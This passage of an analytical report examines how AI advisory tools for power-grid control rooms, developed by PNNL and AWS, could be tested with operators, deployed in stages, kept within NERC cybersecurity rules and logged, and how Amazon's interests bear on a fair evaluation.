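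Only three of them rated their workload, and the researchers had chosen two of those three for their excellent results in the first round. All three rated it zero out of 100, which suggests that the tasks were too easy to reveal any strain. The study also did not compare performance with and without the tool, or test how participants handled poor advice. The EU project that funded it, AI4REALNET, has drawn up a broader test plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks and failures, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

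Results from day-ahead planning may not carry over to an emergency. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. A day ahead, forecasts are uncertain and operators have time to explore several plans. In real time they need one workable plan quickly, and the proposed design lets them narrow the search to one region and a few minutes. A trial of the staged return of load should therefore put operators under realistic time pressure.

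Medicine provides better evidence on wrong advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a fictitious AI that recommended drug doses. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting requests for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29 percent of the safe ones.

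In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 recommendations were right and 100 were wrong. If operators responded to them as these doctors did, they would accept about 639 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones. At the rates in AWS's test, Automated Reasoning checks would approve about 134 right ones and 2 wrong ones. Operators would let through more errors but reject far less good advice. This comparison is rough and probably overstates how well operators would do, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had no time limit. Combining the automated checks with operator review could catch more errors than either alone, but only if operators kept checking advice labeled "valid".

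Users may also like a tool that does not help them. In *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, 18 participants handled 30 simulated trauma cases with decision support, and seven others handled ten without it. Workload averaged 35.0 with the system and 34.7 without it, and the researchers found no objective improvement in performance. Most users still rated the interface positively, and several felt more confident.

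None of these experiments involved a language model. No published experiment appears to have given working grid operators a language model and compared their decisions with and without it. Mylonas and colleagues plan one for their Greek assistant. It will measure time to insight, errors, whether operators' trust matches the tool's reliability, and whether they notice when the assistant has looked up the wrong data. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a similar plan to measure diagnosis time, workload and trust in a control room at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

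### Whether logical explanations help

A language model can write a convincing justification for almost any recommendation, but an explanation based on a solver's result is more constrained. For the breaker example, it could include the rule that permits closing and the supporting facts: the crews are clear, no grounds remain, and the line tripped 90 minutes ago. An operator can check each fact against the control room's log in seconds. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* offers some support for this idea, reporting that explanations people can verify encourage them to check the evidence when they read chest X-rays with AI advice.

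However, an explanation only helps if people look at it. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of their doctors and found that they looked at the AI's recommendations more when these were unsafe. They did not look more at the explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. The doctors seem to have recognised bad doses from experience. Operators may do the same with advice about voltage, but experience helps less when the error is a false report about a crew.

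A logical explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Every step of the reasoning is still correct even if the crew report is false. If the rules contain no variable for the neighbouring line, the explanation will look complete even though it omits that the line is about to overload. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded from their trust survey that making a system more transparent may not be enough, and that developers should also improve its performance.

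A trial could settle much of this by giving operators deliberately wrong advice. The errors should be ones that the logic checks would miss:

- a false fact, such as a crew reported clear when the log shows it still on the line
- a badly translated rule, such as one that requires the supervisor's approval for old trips instead of recent ones
- a missing limit, such as the rating of the neighbouring line

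The explanation shows the false fact and the bad rule, so operators have a fair chance of catching them. It doesn't show that a limit is missing. The explanation would be doing harm if operators accepted errors like the missing limit more often with it than without it.

The team would also have to compare how operators treat right and wrong advice. These invented results show why:

| Version | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
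|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Explanation A | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
| Explanation B | 85% | 10% | 75 points |

Suppose explanation A makes operators more willing to accept any advice, good or bad, while explanation B helps them tell the two apart. A trial that used only correct advice would favour A. The team should also test a prose explanation from a language model, since a logic-based explanation is worth adding only if it helps operators more than prose does.

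Such a trial needs more operators than most control rooms can spare. Suppose 12 operators each see six wrong recommendations with the logical explanation and six without, and a quarter of all the advice is wrong. Each operator then has to judge 48 recommendations, which takes eight hours at ten minutes each. With 72 wrong recommendations in each condition, the trial could probably detect a rise in acceptance of wrong advice from 17 to 34 percent, but not from 17 to 25. PNNL would need to recruit from several utilities. It already offers operators credit towards their NERC certification for taking part in its training research.

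Even then, operators would probably catch more errors in the trial than at work. A quarter of the advice was wrong in the X-ray study and a third in the intensive care study, and errors that frequent keep people alert. A good tool would be wrong far less often, so operators would have less reason to check it. The team could reproduce that low error rate by giving each operator a long run of correct advice and a single error near the end, but it would then see how each operator responds to only one error.

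## Moving from the test to a working control room

A tool could do well in tests in Richland and still fail on a real grid, where the data are messier and a mistake can leave people without power. PNNL has announced no plan to move its tools from the EIOC into a working control room. A cautious utility could introduce them in steps and not show their advice to operators until the third step.

| Step | What happens | Condition for going on |
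|---|---|---|
| Replay | The tool receives recordings of past events on the utility's own grid, with all their gaps and errors | It misses no violation that engineers have confirmed, and its checks approve no harmful advice |
| Silent running | The tool receives live data, but only the test team sees its advice | Harmful advice and delays stay below limits that the team set beforehand |
| Low-risk advice | Operators see the tool's ranking of alarms beside the full list | They notice serious alarms at least as quickly as before, and still do when the tool is off |
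| Wider use | The tool advises on one more task at a time, such as the staged return of load | Each new task has first gone through replay and silent running |
| Withdrawal | The utility switches the tool off because its performance has fallen | The tool returns only after engineers have found the cause and repeated the earlier steps |

In the replay step, a language model could name the cause of a well-known event from its training data instead of working it out from the replayed data. NERC's review of the July 2024 disconnection, for example, is public and may have been in the model's training data. The utility should mostly replay events that nobody has described in public.

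During silent running, agreement with the operators is a poor criterion for passing the tool, because either may be wrong when they differ. Engineers could instead simulate both actions without knowing which one the tool proposed. A silent run may also include few of the events that matter most. Northern Virginia had four large disconnections in about a year. At that rate, a six-month run would include two on average, with a 14 percent chance of none. In most regions, the evidence on disconnections would still have to come from simulation.

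For withdrawal, the utility needs a rule that it has written before anything goes wrong. If the tool produces m harmful recommendations in an average month, and they occur independently, the chance of three or more in one month is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

Suppose the tool gives 300 recommendations a month and one in 500 is harmful, an average of 0.6 harmful recommendations a month. A rule that withdraws the tool after three harmful recommendations in a month would then remove it without good cause about once in three and a half years. If the rate rose to one in 100, the average would be three a month, and the rule would have a 58 percent chance of removing the tool in the first month and an 82 percent chance of removing it within two months. A single error that endangers a crew should be enough to withdraw the tool. The accuracy of the count depends on how well engineers search for errors,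 so they would have to keep simulating the advice afterwards, including advice that operators rejected.

### What the cybersecurity rules allow

A working control room has to follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the mandatory US rules on the grid's cyber and physical security. According to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the standards centre on devices whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. Utilities rate systems made up of these devices as low, medium or high impact, and those with higher ratings must meet stricter requirements.

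No CIP requirement mentions the cloud. Tom Alrich, a consultant who follows these standards, explains in Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* that a team developed the current terms between 2010 and 2012, when most of the industry thought the cloud was too risky to use. The table shows the effects today, based largely on Alrich's account.

| Use of the cloud | Position under the current standards |
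|---|---|
| Systems that do not meet the 15-minute definition | Allowed |
| Low-impact control rooms | Allowed, but few utilities have tried it because they lack guidance |
| Storing protected information (details of protected systems that could help an attacker) | Allowed, under rules that took effect in January 2024 |
| Cloud software that works with protected information | Partly unclear |
| Medium- and high-impact systems, and services that control or monitor access to them | Not forbidden, but utilities have no practical way to prove compliance |

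The last row matters most for a large system operator. The standards protect individual devices, but cloud software runs on many machines and moves between them, sometimes from one data center to another. Amazon would probably have to show that every machine that ran the tool during a three-year audit period met every requirement. Alrich expects no cloud company to agree to that. FERC's staff similarly wrote in 2025 that it was "unlikely that entities can provide the measures needed to demonstrate compliance", as quoted by Industrial Defender, a security company.

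It is debatable whether these rules cover an AI adviser. If the tool for returning load became unavailable, the operator could use the written procedure, and the grid would probably not be harmed within 15 minutes. But the definition also covers misuse, and an operator who followed false advice could overload a line in much less time. Alrich reads the definition as requiring a direct connection to a sensor or control device, which would exclude most advisers, though an auditor might read it differently. On either reading, the definition would cover a tool that could open breakers itself, as some of the plans for EVE@PNNL suggest.

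An advisory system that falls outside the definition may still need protected information, such as network diagrams. NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting* (2024) records that revised standards had clarified how to store such information in the cloud but had not fully resolved how cloud software may use it.

NERC is now writing a second set of standards, the 100 series, which would apply to services as well as devices. NERC (2024) wants them to "enable but not require" cloud use. Utilities would write a security plan for each system, showing how they meet stated objectives and which duties fall to the cloud company. Folkerth (2026) explains in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that a utility could keep the old standards for systems with no cloud component, but any system with one would have to follow the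 new series. A utility could therefore leave its energy management system under the old standards and put AWS's adviser under the new ones, if it could clearly separate the two systems.

That line may be hard to draw. The draft keeps the 15-minute test but applies it to "cyber services or systems", and *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* points out that the draft defines neither term. One auditor might count AWS's language model, logic service and database as a single system, and another might count them as three. Alrich describes a similar dispute over the word "programmable" in the current standards, which NERC never formally settled.

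The timetable has already slipped. In March, Folkerth, who is on the drafting team, gave September 2026 as the target for a first ballot. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) gave the end of 2027 as the goal for finishing the project. By August, NERC had posted drafts of four standards for informal comment, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). Alrich reports that the team no longer expects balloting before early 2027. Alrich, a persistent critic of the team, also thinks the standards are unlikely to take effect before 2030, but several ballots, a FERC decision and a period for utilities to prepare could easily take that long. AWS's tools might be ready years before a large control room could comfortably run them from the cloud.

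A utility could also run the AI on its own machines, as the National Laboratory of the Rockies does with an alarm tool (Choi, 2026, *Control Room of the Future*). The ordinary CIP requirements for devices could still apply, but the utility would at least control the devices and could produce the evidence. It would probably have to accept a smaller language model.

On 1 December the Department of Energy published voluntary guidance on using cloud services to operate energy equipment. PNNL helped run the project that produced it, and AWS was in the working group. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* explains that the process starts with an evaluation, which ends in a formal decision on whether to go ahead, and that deciding against it is a legitimate outcome. The guidance lists separate controls for customers and cloud companies, which a utility could use when drawing up a contract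 with AWS. It does not change the CIP standards or show that a utility complies with them.

### When the link, the data or the model changes

A cloud service that works 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, and those hours could come during a storm. If the tool ran in a data center near the fault, that data center might be on backup power during the event. Its computers should keep working, but the utility would need to confirm that the communication lines would too.

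*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a safety standard under which developers define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them and switch to something safe. A grid advisory tool would leave those conditions if it lost the link, or if four lines were out of service when the tests never went beyond two. In either case, the tool should stop advising and the operator should return to the usual tools. Operators can do this only if they stay in practice. Switching the tool off for one planned shift a month would give them practice and show whether they were losing skill.

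An advisory tool needs to read control room data but doesn't need to send commands to equipment. The utility can prevent it from sending commands by sending data out over a one-way connection and receiving advice over a separate path that leads only to a screen. An attacker who took over the cloud side could not then open a breaker through the tool, but could still display false advice marked "valid". The last check should therefore run on the utility's own machines, using its own readings and rules.

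If the readings are false, that check will also be wrong. The operator could compare them with a second source before an important step, for example by phoning a data center to confirm that it is ready to return. This takes a minute or two, and the staged return of load leaves time for it.

CIP-010, one of the CIP standards, requires utilities to keep a baseline record of how their protected systems are set up and to manage changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model, and so change how a tool behaves, without altering that record. The utility might never learn that it was using an untested tool.

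The contract could require AWS to keep the tested version running and to give notice before replacing it. Each replacement would need new tests. Showing a harmful-advice rate below 1 percent takes 299 unseen scenarios without a failure, so monthly updates would require about 3,600 new scenarios a year. Reusing old scenarios would take less work and would catch many new faults, but developers gradually adapt a tool to any test they see often. A utility would do better to accept one or two updates a year, except for urgent security fixes.

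Some updates also change what a tool can do. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* raises the question of which of these updates should lead a utility to revisit its earlier decisions about access and impact rating. An update that lets an alarm-sorting tool send commands to a substation clearly should. One that lets it search more manuals might need only an access review, to make sure the tool doesn't show protected information to people without permission to see it.

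### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Suppose an operator follows a tool's advice to return a block of load, and a line overloads. To find out why, investigators would need:

- the readings the tool received, the time of each, and the network model it used
- the versions of the language model, its instructions and the translated rules
- each solver run, with its input and result
- the logical translation of the advice, and the verdict
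- what the screen showed, and when
- what the operator did, when, and the reason for accepting or rejecting the advice

With these records, they could tell whether the problem was a false reading, a faulty rule, or advice that was correct when it appeared but out of date by the time the operator acted. If the utility had kept only the final recommendation, they could not tell which of the three had happened.

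The utility has to save the language model's answer because running the model again may produce a different one. Investigators can repeat a power-flow or logic calculation if they have its exact input. They should not treat the model's explanation of its advice as proof of why it gave that advice. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that merely justify an outcome afterwards from those that provide testable evidence.

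Al-Refai and colleagues also call for tamper-evident logs. One way to make them is for each record to store a digital fingerprint of the previous record. Changing an old record changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next record. Somebody who controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so an outside organisation should regularly receive the latest one.

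At ten recommendations a day, a three-year audit period produces about 11,000 records, which is not much to store. Getting access to them may be harder, because some would start out on Amazon's machines. Morgan Lewis advises utilities to consider contract terms on logging, retention, audit rights and notice of changes, since a utility may depend on evidence that its cloud provider holds. The control room should also keep its own copy, or the record could have a gap for the time when the link was down.

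Few utilities may be close to this standard. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most could not reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why". That is one person's judgment, but Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

### How utilities use AI now

Utilities already use AI, mostly for work that leaves time to correct mistakes. Wilden mentions forecasting demand and deciding which maintenance to do first. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, adds inspections, outage modeling and customer service. A bad forecast can be expensive, but operators can adjust as the day goes on, and an engineer can check a photograph of a damaged pole before sending a crew.

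Some tools are closer to the control room. TenneT's operators plan up to a day ahead with GridOptions, which relies on optimisation rather than a language model. In the United States, FERC's staff found in their 2026 audits that AI tools were increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover, although NERC is still working out the cloud rules. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, utilities generally controlled these tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to protected systems and information. PNNL and AWS have in mind something closer to a language model that advises operators on switching during an emergency, which none of these examples shows.

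In September, New York's Public Service Commission decided to require utilities to report on their AI operations twice a year, one of the first such requirements in the country, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The regulators' reason was that growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure, Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

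Twice-yearly reports can show which utilities depend on AI and whether many depend on the same supplier. Utilities would still need a log of individual decisions. A utility could truthfully report that it uses AI to rank alarms but be unable to explain why the tool put a serious alarm at the bottom of the list on a particular night.

### Amazon's two interests

Amazon could gain from the PNNL tests in two ways. AWS sells cloud services and AI tools, and a good result from a national laboratory would help it sell them to utilities. Amazon also runs data centers, which need connections to the grid and add to the demand that makes operators' work harder. Both interests are public, and they are common when companies work with government laboratories. They are a reason to design the tests carefully, but they are not evidence of misconduct.

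The second interest affects which solutions a study compares. A region can prepare for disconnections by giving operators better tools or by requiring data centers to stay connected through voltage dips. Amazon would earn money from the tools and pay part of the cost of the requirement. If PNNL compared only tools, it could find the best one without learning whether ride-through equipment would do more for the same money.

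AWS would also benefit from looser cybersecurity rules, though its arguments for the cloud may well be right. According to Utility Dive, Maggy Powell of AWS told FERC some years ago that cloud technologies were "key" to helping security teams, and that changes in the energy system would increase the data needed to run the grid more than a hundredfold. Folkerth, who doesn't work for a cloud company, likewise says that some security products are becoming weaker and more expensive outside the cloud.

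There is a good case for including Amazon. It has unusual expertise in formal reasoning, and its researchers published their own checker's low recall along with its high soundness. It also presumably knows how its data centers' batteries, dip counters and protection are set, which outsiders have had to guess. If AWS gave PNNL the settings and recordings from even one site, PNNL could model that site and test the model against a disturbance not used for tuning. That might be more useful to grid operators than the software. Amazon can also pay for more computing than a laboratory might be able to afford, though neither organisation has disclosed who is paying for this project.

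AWS's work with Brookhaven National Laboratory serves the second interest more directly. Brookhaven is developing GridSearch, a program that screens thousands of possible places to connect data centers, power plants and factories to find those that would disturb the grid least. It uses an open-source AI model of the grid that IBM, Hydro-Québec and several laboratories have contributed to. AWS will supply computing and expertise to extend it to the major US transmission grids. Brookhaven says GridSearch runs simulations in minutes that used to take months, and hopes to cut the time it takes to connect to the grid from years to months. *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon Web Services Team Up to Accelerate GridSearch AI Project* (Jamison, 2026) reported the partnership on 1 July, nearly four weeks before PNNL announced its own.

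An error in GridSearch should be easier to catch than one in a control room, because engineers can study a proposed site in full before anybody builds there. But if GridSearch succeeds, large loads will connect sooner, and operators will have less time to prepare for them. Brookhaven could help by including in its site searches how many data centers a single fault would disconnect, as well as whether the lines can carry their demand.

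Both partnerships are part of a wider set of agreements. The Department of Energy has signed a memorandum with AWS that covers AI and advanced computing at all 17 national laboratories. In December 2025 the Department announced agreements with 24 organisations for the Genesis Mission, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Amazon is therefore not the Department's only partner on AI, and PNNL could turn to other companies for comparison.

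### Safeguards for a fair evaluation

PNNL could deal with most of these concerns by publishing its tasks, measures and pass marks before the tests begin. Utilities could then object in time if the tasks did not resemble their work.

The tests should include rival tools, such as Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind and the National Laboratory of the Rockies' alarm tool, under the same conditions. Including conventional optimisation software would show whether the task needs a language model at all. Each tool's developers should set it up, because a team usually gets the best results from the system it knows.

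Another national laboratory could write and score the unseen scenarios, but it might not be fully independent, because several laboratories have their own tools and some work with AWS. The reviewers should therefore include engineers and operators from utilities that have not bought the product. These reviewers would face the consequences of a bad decision and have less reason to favour any of the developers.

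PNNL should also release the results of unsuccessful tests. Suppose a tool is no better than the usual ones, and the team runs ten separate tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a favourable result by luck. The chance that at least one looks favourable is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A reader who saw only that test would be misled, even if every number in it was correct.

Some details may have to stay secret. Hay wants the tools to help keep military aircraft and ships operating during an attack, and a full account of how to deceive the tools would help an attacker. PNNL could still publish the number of failures in each type of scenario and how serious they were, and give the details to reviewers with security clearance. AWS's contract would have to permit this, so the two organisations should agree on it before either knows the results.
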